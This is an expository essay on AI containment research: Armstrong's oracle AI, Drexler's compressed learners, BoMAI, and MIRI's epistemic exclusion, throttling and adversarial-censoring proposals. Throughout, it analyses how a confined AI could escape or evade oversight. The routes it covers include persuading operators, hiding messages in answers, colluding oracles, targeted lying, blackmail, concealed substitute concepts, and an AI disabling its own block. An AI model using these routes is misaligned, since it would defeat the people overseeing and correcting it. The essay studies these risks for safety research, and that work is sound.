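While MIRI was looking for a mathematical theory of safe AI, Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) took more interest in containment. Several of its researchers asked how to get useful work out of an untrusted AI. Stuart Armstrong studied confined systems that only answer questions, and Drexler proposed learners that start with almost no knowledge of the world.

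### What an oracle can learn from a question

An oracle AI has no robot arms or internet connection, and people communicate with it only by text. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) considers it safer than a "genie", which carries out its owner's wishes, or an AI that acts on its own goals. He still considers it dangerous because it could talk people into releasing it. He notes that Yudkowsky got out in three of five games when he role-played a confined AI. A superintelligent oracle would argue better than Yudkowsky. It could also supply brilliant designs with hidden flaws, or become so important to the economy that nobody would dare switch it off.

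Some of Armstrong's precautions limit what the oracle knows or how much it can communicate. He thinks restricting its answers would be very useful. Among the other measures, he ranks wiping the oracle's memory after each run first, running it inside several nested virtual machines (simulated computers) next, and restricting the information it receives last. This order comes from a longer paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012).

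An oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" sends at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, per answer. If it may state a probability to three figures, it has about a thousand possible replies and can send up to 10 bits. A hundred answers can then carry about 1,000 bits instead of 158. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English text contains roughly one bit per letter, so 158 bits could hide a message of a sentence or two, and 1,000 bits a long paragraph. Neither limit stops an oracle from steering people with the answers themselves, for example by saying "no" whenever somebody asks whether a rival technology would work.

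An oracle whose memory is wiped can't remember, for example, which argument persuaded the last questioner, so it can't carry out some kinds of long-term plan. Nested virtual machines are meant to hide from the oracle which level is the real one. Armstrong expects them to help mainly with a highly technical oracle that answers technical questions.

Armstrong ranks input restrictions last because the oracle can deduce so much from any question. Suppose somebody asks whether a drug is safe for a 70-kilogram adult. The question reveals that the people outside have bodies of about that mass, that they fall ill, and that they understand enough chemistry to make drugs but not enough to predict what the drugs will do. The person asking may not have meant to reveal any of this, and can't calculate how much the question gives away, because an exact calculation would use the weights of Solomonoff induction,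 which no computer can calculate. Any superintelligence would approximate those weights better than its makers could, so the makers might make a serious mistake and never find out. Armstrong allows exceptions only in certain closed situations.

This is close to Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that a little data reveals a great deal, and it has the same gap. It shows that people can't certify an oracle as ignorant, but it doesn't show that the oracle will learn any particular fact they want to hide. For example, the question about the drug contains no information about the guard's name or the lock on the door.

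Withholding knowledge also makes an oracle less useful. An oracle can't give good advice about an epidemic without knowing about viruses, cities and people, which are the subjects its makers would most like to withhold. An oracle at the safe extreme would report only whether a mathematical theorem has a proof. According to Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI alignment, people might be able to build such a system safely, but nobody can see how to save the world with it.

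### Facts worth hiding from an oracle

Armstrong describes two cases in which an oracle's ignorance would help its makers. In one, they put the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate. A lie succeeds only if every oracle tells the same one. If there are k equally tempting lies and n oracles each pick one at random, the chance that they all agree is

k × (1/k)ⁿ = 1/kⁿ⁻¹.

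With a hundred possible lies and three oracles, the chance that all three choose the same lie is one in 10,000. But oracles that knew one another's goals could work out which lie the others would choose, and the calculation would no longer apply. Armstrong therefore wants the oracles to have different motivations and not to know one another's, and calls this a rare case in which restricting input is useful.

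The oracle should also not know which of its answers people will check. Armstrong suggests asking only questions that people could answer themselves with enough time, and checking a random sample of 1,000 answers. If all of them are right, the makers can be 95 per cent confident that the oracle gets fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such questions wrong, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. They have to choose the sample after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that could predict the choice might tell the truth only where it expected a check. The method doesn't protect against an oracle that lies only once, on the most important question. It also can't be used on questions that are too hard for people to answer, which are a large part of the reason for building an oracle.

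### Why the oracle needs several layers of protection

Armstrong does not expect any of these measures to contain a superintelligence on its own, but he defends them because each removes some of the ways it could escape. A sealed room with no moving parts prevents physical escape. The oracle could still try to persuade people to let it out, but short answers and a wiped memory make this slower. He also prefers simple barriers to sophisticated ones, because an oracle might hack an advanced electronic lock but can't break down a wall if it has no body.

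He also argues that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe AI that acts in the world. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would give an independent AI different values, but they would all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. Its designers therefore have much less to describe, though they still have to define "staying in" so that the oracle can give off waste heat but can't fire a laser.

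Armstrong thinks people already have a good idea of how to restrict an oracle's abilities, and that research on its motivation would achieve more. But restricting an oracle's knowledge and shaping its motivation can conflict. If developers train an oracle by rewarding answers that people like, it learns to model people in detail and to say whatever earns their approval, because they are the source of its rewards. This training teaches the oracle the human psychology that a cautious designer would have wanted to withhold.

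Armstrong calls the exercise "generally discouraging" but still recommends directing research on highly intelligent AI towards oracles. His paper with Sandberg and Bostrom likewise concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. His later paper, *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), considers the oracle's incentives. One of its designs, the counterfactual oracle, is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it has no reason to write answers that manipulate the reader.

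### Drexler's distilled learner

Armstrong's oracle already knows a lot, and its makers can't tell what else it will infer. Drexler wanted to start instead with a learner that has hardly any knowledge, and then record everything people teach it. He assumed that some AI systems can already write better AI systems, that nobody understands how they work inside, that commercial pressure guarantees people will use them, and that nobody has a complete solution to the dangers. His proposal was meant to gain time and perhaps help find that solution.

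The "MDL" in the title of his report stands for minimum description length, the number of bits in the smallest file from which a computer can rebuild a thing. A billion digits of pi have a short description because a small program can calculate them, while a record of a billion coin tosses has no description much shorter than the record itself. An untrained neural network may take up gigabytes, but its description is short if its random weights come from a standard generator with a known starting number. Training lengthens the description by adding facts to the weights that no short program could produce.

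Drexler's method begins with an AI that can improve other AI systems. Normally its developers would ask it for a more intelligent system. Drexler would have them ask for a smaller one that can still learn. If L(A) is the description length of a candidate A, and S(A) is its test score after it has studied a set course, the task is to

minimise L(A), provided that S(A) ≥ s,

where s is the pass mark. The timing of the test matters a great deal. Suppose that a candidate contains a dictionary of 50,000 words that takes up 30 bits per word. If the test requires it to use the language at once, it has to keep the dictionary. If it can first study a word list, deleting the dictionary saves 1.5 million bits and costs nothing. The search for the smallest candidate therefore removes anything that a course can easily teach and keeps the ability to learn.

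The developers then expand the compact result into a practical learner and make many copies. They teach each copy one speciality from material they have inspected, a practice Drexler calls knowledge metering. One copy might learn to prove theorems and another to design computer chips. The developers can compress a trained copy again, testing only its speciality, to produce a specialist that has lost the ability to learn. They can also start every task from the same saved copy.

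One worry is that an untrustworthy AI would be doing the compressing. Drexler replies that writing a compact learner is an ordinary programming task, like writing a compact chess program, and doesn't require the AI to modify itself. A plan for acting in the outside world would have to contain many facts about that world, which would take up space without improving the test score. A hostile AI might build a plan into parts the learner needs. Drexler expects the compression to replace those parts with simpler ones that do the same job, without anyone having to understand them. But the same AI, or one like it, chooses the replacements. His safer answer is to go back to a copy of the AI saved before it could scheme, which assumes that such a copy exists and can already improve other systems.

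### What fits into ten megabytes

Description length puts a firm limit on what the compressed learner can know. Suppose that its complete description fits into 10 megabytes. That is

10,000,000 bytes × 8 = 80,000,000 bits,

so there are only 2⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible files of that length. If W is the state of the world and A is the learner, the information that A contains about W satisfies

I(W; A) ≤ H(A) ≤ 80,000,000 bits.

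This is the limit on how much a message can reveal, with the learner itself treated as the message. It holds no matter how intelligent the learner is or how obscurely it stores its facts. Some of the 80 million bits must describe how to learn. If that takes 50 million bits, at most 30 million are left for everything else.

At one bit per letter, eighty million bits could still hold about 130 novels of 100,000 words each. Many dangerous facts would take far fewer. A virus genome of 10,000 letters, each one of four kinds, takes 20,000 bits, or a four-thousandth of the limit. A random twelve-character password takes about 80 bits, and recording whether the learner is in a test takes one. The limit therefore rules out a learner with encyclopedic knowledge, but not one that has kept a single short, dangerous fact.

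For this reason, most of the protection has to come from the search for the smallest learner, which removes facts that don't help in the test. But no general procedure can find the shortest description or prove that a short one is the shortest, so Drexler promises only the most compact learner the first AI could build with its resources. If the developers get a 10-megabyte learner when 9 megabytes would have been enough, eight million of its bits are unaccounted for.

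They also have to count the tools they use to unpack the file. Drexler suggests writing the description in a high-level programming language and letting it call a library of ready-made algorithms. That is sensible engineering, but a learner that can look things up in the library has access to whatever it contains, so the limit applies to the file and the library together.

### What the specialists would learn from their work

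The limit also applies only at the start. Every lesson and task brings in more information, and a system that receives a megabyte an hour could double its initial 10 megabytes in ten hours. Drexler therefore relies on inspected lessons, saved copies and narrow connections between specialists.

He shows how this would work with an AI system for engineers. A "chat-and-sketch" program talks to the user and draws diagrams. Its knowledge covers the user's language and the terms of one branch of engineering. A second specialist turns the diagrams and tables into a purely physical description of the problem. Other specialists generate designs, test them in simulation and score them, all without receiving any English text. A curator stores the best designs in a catalogue, where later searches can find them. The system as a whole improves with experience, but it retains a collection of designs rather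 than a history of its users.

One of Drexler's examples is the design of hypersonic aircraft. He thinks developers could train specialist systems for this work without teaching them language, politics or geophysics, though it might take some care. Geophysics would be difficult to keep out. A system that designs aircraft has to know the strength of gravity and how quickly the air thins with height, and it could work out a good deal about the planet from these. If the aircraft has a cockpit, the system could also infer things about the pilot from the dimensions of the seat and the limits on acceleration. This knowledge wouldn't give the system a plan of escape, but it shows why Drexler conceded that it can be very hard to judge what a system will infer.

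Drexler also admits that AI systems that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination. Systems specialising in language, planning and engineering could together have broad abilities that none of them had alone. Even a system with a single speciality may not stay narrow, since designing a circuit and planning a campaign both involve finding means to an end. He says his techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, but hopes they will widen the range of uses that people can recognise as safe.

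### Today's models and Drexler's separation

In 2015 Drexler could say that machine learning already separated learning from knowledge, and this is still true of an untrained network. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, came close to his ideal specialist. It started with the rules of the game and became better than any human player without learning anything about people.

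Language models have made it harder to separate the ability to learn from knowledge. An untrained network can't follow an instruction or learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. It acquires those abilities, along with facts, while learning to predict enormous amounts of text. The general learner that Drexler wanted is now partly a product of training, and developers have no simple way to extract it without the facts.

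Levine, Duvenaud and Radford's talkie, the 2026 model trained only on text from before 1931, has 13 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, it takes up 26 gigabytes, or 2,600 times as much as the ten-megabyte learner. Not all of that space holds facts, but its size only limits the model's knowledge to 208 billion bits, which is too loose a limit to be useful. Distillation, in the sense engineers usually give the word, doesn't help either, because it trains a small model to imitate a large one and so passes on as much of the large model's knowledge as the small one can hold.

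The InquiTree agents' weaker results on recent papers and the talkie models' trouble with Python both suggest that ability still depends heavily on stored knowledge. The web contains a great deal of Python, so the historical models may have done worse than the web-trained models only because they had more to learn. The historical models' few correct programs show that a general ability to learn can carry over to a subject missing from the training data, as Drexler's plan requires, but so far the ability is weak.

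Drexler partly anticipated the problem. He wrote that compression could separate learning from knowledge again if the two had become entangled, but he assumed an AI that could redesign other AI systems from top to bottom. Of his other measures, the saved copy applies best to language models. Their weights ordinarily stay the same during a conversation, so each new conversation starts from the same state unless the developer adds a memory for keeping notes. But that state already includes much of what people have published.

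### Removing the reason to use what it knows

A developer who can't make a system ignorant might try to give it no reason to use its knowledge outside the box it runs in. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such a design, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). None of the three lists FHI as an affiliation, but they drew on AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, and on FHI's work on oracles.

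BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode consists of a fixed number of these exchanges. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI receives no reward for the remaining exchanges. It is "myopic" because it chooses its actions only to maximise the reward in the current episode.

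Suppose BoMAI could persuade the operator to seize a power station for it. By the time the operator has left the room, the episode is over and its rewards are fixed, so seizing the power station can't increase BoMAI's reward. This reasoning doesn't depend on BoMAI being ignorant. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that the outside world exists, and they argue that BoMAI would keep to its task even if it became omniscient. An operator who wants a cancer treatment can therefore give it all the relevant data.

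BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise, and it could get this wrong. It might model its reward as whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. As long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model fits the evidence as well as the correct one. BoMAI could then try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator gets somebody to change that number.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising hypotheses that need a lot of memory during an episode. A hypothesis that uses ℓ cells of memory to predict the episode's rewards starts with a weight proportional to

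βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1.

If a hypothesis makes the reward depend on what the operator does outside the room, it has to simulate the outside world as well as the room, which should take more memory. If it needs ten extra memory cells and β is 1/1,000, its weight falls by a factor of 10³⁰. Hypotheses can use unlimited memory between episodes, so BoMAI can still learn about the outside world, but it comes to treat that world as unchanging during an episode.

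They prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually settles on hypotheses in which its actions can't affect its rewards by way of the outside world. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some of the early episodes. These results depend on several assumptions:

- The true account of the world, and of the mentor's behaviour, is among the hypotheses BoMAI considers. To be sure of this, it has to consider something like every computable hypothesis, so no real computer could run it.
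- Every sufficiently accurate hypothesis of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the truth does. The only evidence offered is that, among the better programs on a public leaderboard for simple games and control tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.
- No information leaves the room while the door is closed, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

A strong penalty also slows learning. With β at 1/1,024, a hypothesis needs ten extra bits of evidence for each cell of memory it uses. If an accurate model of the room needs a billion cells, it starts ten billion bits behind a model that needs none. The theorem guarantees that the true model eventually catches up, but it puts no limit on how long that takes.

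BoMAI could still cause harm even with no goals outside the room. It is rewarded for convincing the operator, so it may propose a medical treatment that looks excellent but turns out to be useless or poisonous. Cohen and colleagues think people can correct such deception by trial and error, for instance by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its own proposal. They take blackmail more seriously, because BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. They answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

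The theorem covers only the long run. Cohen and colleagues expect that, early on, BoMAI will learn that opening the door ends its rewards well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Their design therefore relies on ignorance during this early period. A system built from a present-day language model would lack that protection, because it would start with detailed knowledge of the outside world.

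## MIRI's designs for an AI that does not think about chosen subjects

Cohen and colleagues would let an AI learn about the outside world but give it no reason to act there. Yudkowsky had already considered giving an AI no reason to learn about certain subjects in the first place. He had argued in 2008 that a superintelligence could work out a great deal from very little data, so withholding data seemed unreliable. But an AI that can work something out doesn't necessarily do so, and perhaps people could build one that didn't think about those subjects.

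*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky 2015) describes an AI that does not model a chosen part of physical or mathematical reality, or models it only with a restricted class of models that can't be fully accurate. For example, a weather forecaster who may consult only the calendar can learn that July is usually warm, but he can't predict Tuesday's storm, however much data he has. An AI with similarly crude models of its operator could learn that she arrives at nine and approves most requests, without representing what she believes or fears.

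If the AI can inspect and rewrite itself, the exclusion also has to be reflectively stable, meaning the AI would choose to keep it. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to achieve this. His note and other people's forum posts on the same problem are personal writings, not official MIRI papers.

### The behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky's main example was an AI that doesn't model human minds closely. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an index of the subject, lists it as a "behaviorist genie". Like Armstrong's genie, it carries out tasks for its user. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied what people do and avoided talking about what goes on in their heads.

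A genie like this would have trouble manipulating its programmers. It would also be less likely to commit what Yudkowsky calls mindcrime, simulating a person in such detail that the simulation is conscious and can suffer. If the designers also kept it from modelling its own mind, it would have more trouble redesigning itself. It would still understand materials and machines. Arbital considers it one of the few proposals for a restricted AI that might be both safer to build and able to do something of great importance.

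The restriction has a serious drawback. An AI that barely understands people can't easily work out what they mean by an instruction. If they asked for a cheaper bridge, the AI might not realize that they would object to one that collapsed after ten years. Arbital calls the restriction very severe because it rules out many of the obvious ways to teach an AI what people value.

One possible design is an AI that can modify itself but has an internal detector for modelling problems that might lead it to model a mind. The detector passes these problems to a small set of approved models. This is hard because people's decisions affect almost everything the AI might model, including the price of copper, the traffic on a bridge and the wear on a staircase. To prevent mindcrime, the designers would also need a test that clears a computation only if it is certainly not a person. The test would have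 to clear enough computations for the AI to think with, since a test that cleared nothing would also meet the first condition.

The other design is an AI that doesn't improve itself and whose makers understand every algorithm it uses. They must approve each new subject before the AI may study it, and they never approve human psychology. According to Arbital, this could require a great deal of vigilance if the AI tried to set up a new model of people every second. If each of those 86,400 daily requests took one minute to check, sixty people would have to be on duty at all times.

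The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano commented that the idea might become relevant one day, but that this was too unlikely for anyone to work on it while more urgent problems remained.

### Why an AI might have to avoid thinking about aliens

Yudkowsky also wanted early AI systems not to think about superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. An AI could come to the subject innocently, for instance by asking why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. One explanation is that civilisations build superintelligences whose behaviour is hard to see from Earth. To judge how likely this is, the AI might model such a machine. A detailed enough model of a superintelligence is itself a superintelligence, running on the AI's own hardware, and if it is hostile it may look for a way to take over.

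Christiano did not find this at all worrying. He thought researchers should have very solid grounds before raising dangers that sound so strange, because otherwise people would also dismiss the serious ones. Yudkowsky agreed that he would not start with this danger when talking to sceptics. But he was thinking of an AI with great computing power whose limited goals keep it from using most of that power. Those limits would not apply to a hostile mind that the AI happened to simulate.

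The AI could also come under a distant mind's influence without simulating it in full. It might reason that a machine somewhere is trying to fill the universe with paper clips and would do something terrible unless the AI adopted the same goal. The AI might then give in to this threat even though nobody had sent it. Or it might conclude that it probably lives in a simulation run by such a machine, and try to please the machine. Bostrom's anthropic capture relies on the same reasoning to make an AI behave, but here the reasoning would benefit somebody hostile.

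Excluding aliens from an AI's thinking should limit it less than excluding human minds. As Arbital notes, nobody can see any aliens, so an AI that ignores them should be able to explain everything else as well as before. An AI that ignored people would also misunderstand roads, prices and hospitals.

### The basement and the number 333

Yudkowsky's first example of the difficulty is an AI that predicts everything else in the world very well but neither knows nor wants to know what is in your basement. The difficulty arises because the basement affects the rest of the world.

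Suppose that one house in ten in your town has a pottery kiln in the basement. Half of the houses with a kiln receive deliveries of clay, against 1 per cent of the others. Ninety per cent of the houses with a kiln have high electricity bills, against 5 per cent of the others. Clay and bills have no other connection. The AI must not think about kilns, but its job is to forecast electricity bills. Before it hears of any delivery, the chance of a high bill at your house is

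0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135,

or 13.5 per cent. Then a lorry brings you clay. An AI that could think about kilns would use Bayes' rule to raise the probability that you own one from 10 per cent to about 85 per cent, and its forecast of a high bill would become

0.847 × 0.9 + 0.153 × 0.05 ≈ 0.77.

An AI without the concept of a kiln can make the same forecast by noticing in the town's records that 77 per cent of clay buyers have high bills. Anyone who knows the rates for houses with and without kilns can then recover the forbidden probability from the forecast:

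(0.77 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) ≈ 0.85.

The same houses may also have warm ground floors and send boxes of mugs to the market. The simplest way for the AI to keep track of all this is to invent one hidden quantity that is high for some houses and low for others. This quantity does the same job as a model of the basement, though it technically isn't one. Yudkowsky expected many naive solutions to end this way, because a substitute model makes the AI more accurate about everything except the basement. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the AI ignore the clay too, and its forecast for your bill would stay at 13.5 per cent.

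His second example is a very good mathematician who never knows or cares whether 333 is prime. She would have to ignore casting out nines, the rule that a number is divisible by 9 if the sum of its digits is, whenever she saw 333 in decimal form. She would also have trouble if somebody asked her to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), because the answer is 333 and so 3 is one of its factors. She also couldn't safely learn that 331 is the 67th prime and 337 the 68th, since that leaves no room for a prime in between.

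The contents of a basement in your town are contingent in Drexler's sense, so an AI that received no data from the town could not discover them. Withholding data would not stop the AI from factorising 333, which requires only reasoning. An exclusion that covers mathematics therefore has to control what the AI thinks about as well as what it observes.

After raising these problems, Yudkowsky says that a partial exclusion may be good enough, because its practical purpose may not require an AI that knows nothing about the excluded subject and predicts everything else perfectly. If the basement contains a safe, the AI can know about the safe, the kiln and the damp as long as it doesn't know the combination. Similarly, a behaviorist genie could know that its operators eat lunch and dislike noise if it can't work out which lie they would believe.

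Even a partial exclusion has to be checked, and a substitute model of the excluded subject may be hard to detect. *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (TsviBT, 2022) calls such a substitute a conceptual Doppelgänger, meaning a concept that serves some of the same purposes as another but is separate from it in the mind. Astronomers had two such concepts of Venus before they realised that the morning star and the evening star were the same planet. A mind could likewise plan how to move an object with the shape and density of a coffee cup without using its concept of a coffee cup. If people punish a mind for thinking about a subject, or remove the part that does so, TsviBT expects it to develop Doppelgängers by default as it looks for other ways to understand the world.

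An inspector could search for anything in the mind that carries a lot of information about the forbidden subject. This might expose a crude deception, in which the mind keeps one set of concepts for show and a matching set, the Doppelgänger, for its real thoughts. But a Doppelgänger can also be partial, encrypted or spread thinly through many other skills. The mind may even keep no permanent copy and rebuild it from other parts when needed.

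### Vetoing computations that reveal too much

An AI with enormous computing power could learn about people mainly by thinking. After a conversation with one programmer, it might simulate possible universes until it found one containing that programmer, then test arguments on the simulated programmer. A proposal on MIRI's research forum in early 2016 was meant to prevent this by throttling, or rationing, the computational results an agent may use.

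To ration them, somebody has to measure how much one computation reveals about another. TsviBT (2016), in *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty*, starts with a predictor P that assigns probabilities to the results of computations it has not run. It also has a knowledge base K, a list of results it already knows. The information that computation X gives about computation Y is the difference between

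P(Y | K) and P(Y | K ∪ {X = x}),

that is, between the predictor's estimate of Y before and after it learns that the result of X is x.

This differs from the ordinary measure of information. Suppose that X and Y are two unrelated, difficult computations, each of which produces a 0 or a 1, and that Z is 1 when exactly one of them produces a 1. At first the predictor gives X, Y and Z each a probability of one half of being 1. By the ordinary measure, learning Y reveals nothing about Z, because X is still unknown. But a predictor that no longer has to work on Y can spend all its effort on X. In TsviBT's example, its confidence in the right answer for Z might then rise to 0.8. Its uncertainty would fall from 1 bit to about 0.72, so learning Y would have supplied about 0.28 bits of what the post calls logical information.

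The protocol has an agent, an overseer and a person in a box who approves or rejects plans, such as plans for curing cancer. The overseer predicts better than the agent. When the agent proposes a computation, the overseer works out how much the result would improve its own prediction of the person's replies. If the improvement is too large, the overseer vetoes the computation. Otherwise the computation runs, and its result joins a knowledge base that the agent can use. Eventually the agent presents a plan.

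The argument for safety is that the agent could manipulate the person only if it could predict their replies well from the knowledge base. The overseer is the better predictor, so it could then predict them too, but it has stopped the knowledge base from ever becoming that informative. In principle, the agent could use the full power of a superintelligence on chemistry and remain ignorant of the person who reads its plans.

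The protocol's author lists many ways it could fail, and one of them seems fatal. A good plan is one that a person would approve, so finding one reveals something about the person. If the agent discovers a reliable cure for cancer, the overseer can predict much better what the person will say to the agent. A strict overseer would therefore veto every computation that leads to something people want.

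The overseer also has to be ignorant for the measurement to work. If it can calculate the person's replies by itself, no result improves its prediction, so it approves everything. The problem gets worse as the knowledge base grows, because the overseer needs more time to read it, and with more time it can work out more about the person. Results that were uninformative when it approved them may then become informative.

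The agent also learns from each veto that the computation would have revealed a lot about the person. And it might unwittingly request a program that is a superintelligence. Such a program could search for results that the overseer will wrongly approve, then use them to take over the agent.

The overseer could also ration the wrong quantity. Suppose that the person either accepts a plan or rejects it for one of four equally likely reasons, and that the chance of rejection is one half. There is 1 bit of uncertainty about the decision and, half the time, 2 bits about the reason, which makes 2 bits altogether. If a computation shows that the person will reject the plan with 90 per cent probability, the total becomes

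0.47 + 0.9 × 2 ≈ 2.27 bits.

The agent has become almost sure of the decision, but the total uncertainty has gone up, so an overseer that measured only the total would allow the computation. Limiting each computation separately would not be safe either, because a hundred computations that each reveal a hundredth of a bit could together answer a yes-or-no question.

Some harm requires little knowledge of people. An agent could destroy a city without modelling its inhabitants, and a simple learning program with plenty of data about human behaviour could find ways to manipulate people without elaborate reasoning about them. TsviBT adds that if the same method is used against mindcrime, an overseer that examines a computation closely enough to recognise a suffering mind may create one in the process.

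The protocol assumed a theory of how to assign probabilities to computations nobody has run, but no satisfactory one existed. Later that year, MIRI's *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented such a theory. Its guarantees mostly concern the long run, but an overseer has to be right about every computation from the first one onwards. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wrote on the forum as TsviBT, had already concluded that throttling would not work.

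### Training a network against a reader

The other technical proposal came from a MIRI research workshop and suits neural networks better. It builds on a method that Edwards and Storkey developed in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) to make automated decisions fairer. A bank might want to predict people's incomes without taking their sex into account. As in the basement example, deleting the column that records sex is not enough, because the system can infer it from related facts such as occupation.

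Edwards and Storkey train several networks together. An encoder turns the input X into an internal representation R. A predictor uses R to estimate the answer Y that people want, a decoder tries to rebuild the input from R, and an adversary tries to read the forbidden variable S from R. The combined loss is

L = αC + βD + γE,

where C is the decoder's error, D is the adversary's success and E is the predictor's error. The weights α, β and γ set how much each one counts. When S is either 0 or 1 and the adversary gives it a probability Adv(R) of being 1, its success is the average of

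S log Adv(R) + (1 − S) log(1 − Adv(R)).

With logarithms to base 2, D is 0 if the adversary is always certain and right, and −1 if it can only guess between two equally common answers. The adversary adjusts its weights to raise D, and the encoder adjusts its own to lower it. In practice, the computer works out which change to the representation would help the adversary and makes the opposite change. The encoder could leave the adversary guessing by giving every input the same representation, but the other two terms of the loss prevent this, because the predictor and the decoder would then have no information about the input.

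Edwards and Storkey tested the method by predicting, without using gender, which of about 45,000 people in census records earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They also predicted, without using race, which patients would return to hospital. For most trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, their results were significantly better than those of the previous leading method. A third experiment removed surnames written across photographs of faces. But training could be delicate, because the encoder gets only a weak signal to learn from if the adversary is too good and a useless one if it is poor, and they offered no proof that training would settle on a solution.

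The workshop idea, described in *Censoring out-of-domain representations*, applies this to an AI that should keep to one subject. Such an AI might otherwise solve its task by manipulating people or tampering with its own sensors. The designers would add adversaries that try to read knowledge about outside subjects from its representations, and train it to make them fail. They would not demand complete ignorance. They would first build a crude model of the outside world that they know to be safe, and erase only what the AI knows beyond it. If D₀ is the score that the crude model allows, this amounts to replacing the term βD with

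β × max(0, D − D₀).

One suggested use is an AI that does chemistry in a closed box and knows only simple things about the world outside, including its own hardware, which is outside the box. Another is an AI that plays text adventures without understanding human psychology better than a basic language model does. A third would choose the posts that users of a social network see, under the same limit. The chemistry AI is the most promising of these. An AI that succeeds by keeping people reading has to learn what keeps people reading, so its task would require the knowledge that the adversary is meant to keep out, much as the overseer in the throttling protocol would veto a cure for cancer.

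One commenter objected that each adversary needs a specific definition of what to detect, so the AI would learn whatever was most useful that none of them detected. A reply agreed that the method suits particular forbidden facts and that there seemed to be no good way to use it on all outside knowledge. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) later extended the method from yes-or-no variables to ones with many categories or a continuous scale, and reports only limited damage to the network's other abilities.

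Another commenter suggested a whitelist, which names the permitted subject and forbids the rest. The designers would start with a censor that could erase everything the AI knows, for example by making its output indistinguishable from random bits. They would then train the censor to be ignorant of the permitted subject, so that it could no longer erase the AI's knowledge of that subject. The designers would not have to list every dangerous topic, but they would still need examples to define the permitted subject, and those examples might cover too much or too little. The commenter proposed trying the method on a translation program that has learned to translate between languages A and B and between B and C, and can therefore translate between A and C. Researchers could suppress translation from A to C and see whether translation from C to A disappeared too.

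According to the same discussion, censoring would not be robust in extremely capable systems. It makes outside knowledge less rewarding to acquire, but not impossible. An AI in a sealed laboratory would have a strong incentive to learn obvious facts about what lies just outside, and a weaker one to learn distant or subtle facts before it knew the nearby ones. Censoring opposes these incentives, and it works as long as it is stronger than they are. Even if an adversary fails to read a fact, the AI may have stored it in a form that a better reader, or another part of the AI, could still use.

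### How an exclusion differs from a box

These designs have the same purpose as containment and can fail in a similar way. Their designers have to think of every fact that could lead the AI to a forbidden one, just as the designers of a containment system have to think of every way out.

Yudkowsky doubted that a box would hold a superintelligence, because the AI would keep looking for a way out that its makers had missed. He hoped that an AI with an epistemic exclusion would not look for one. He, Soares and two co-authors took the same attitude in MIRI's 2015 work on corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to let people correct it. They thought it unwise to build a system that has a reason to resist its makers but can't, and looked for one that would never have such a reason.

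Throttling does not meet this standard. The overseer can block computations that the agent would like to run, so the agent has a strong incentive to get rid of it, as the protocol's author points out. Censoring comes closer because it shapes the network as it learns, leaving no overseer to remove. But the task still rewards the forbidden knowledge throughout training. A reflectively stable exclusion would remove the incentive altogether, but nobody knew how to build one.

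Yudkowsky still had this aim in 2022, when he wrote a list of principles for a limited AI as part of an online novel. He wanted the AI to avoid modelling minds, to learn only what its task required, and to do most of its thinking within one subject at a time. For instance, an AI working out how to build a molecular machine should not be reasoning about its operators.

### Whether an AI would remove its own blind spot

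A later LessWrong post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, argues that an exclusion would not last even if people managed to install one. Its example is a hypothetical superintelligence with the single modest task of putting on a plate two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level but not the molecular level. Its makers have given it harmless goals and blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences.

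The AI reads *True Names*, a novella by Vernor Vinge in which hackers hunt a criminal whose delayed replies suggest that he may not be on Earth. It begins to wonder whether its makers are who they appear to be. Then it notices that its thoughts fail whenever they turn to distant superintelligences. The most likely explanation is that its makers installed the block to protect it, but a hostile superintelligence impersonating them might have done the same to avoid detection. Because the AI cares about the real humanity, it feels obliged to make sure, and it removes the block. The post concludes that people should instead make the AI able to think about such minds without falling under their influence.

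The story is most convincing as an argument against simply blocking an otherwise curious AI from thinking about a subject. It also includes a problem that Yudkowsky's note leaves out. Even an AI with no curiosity about aliens has a reason to investigate them if it wants to protect people and aliens might be a threat. To make the exclusion stable, the designers would also have to deal with that motive, which follows from a goal they would otherwise want the AI to have.

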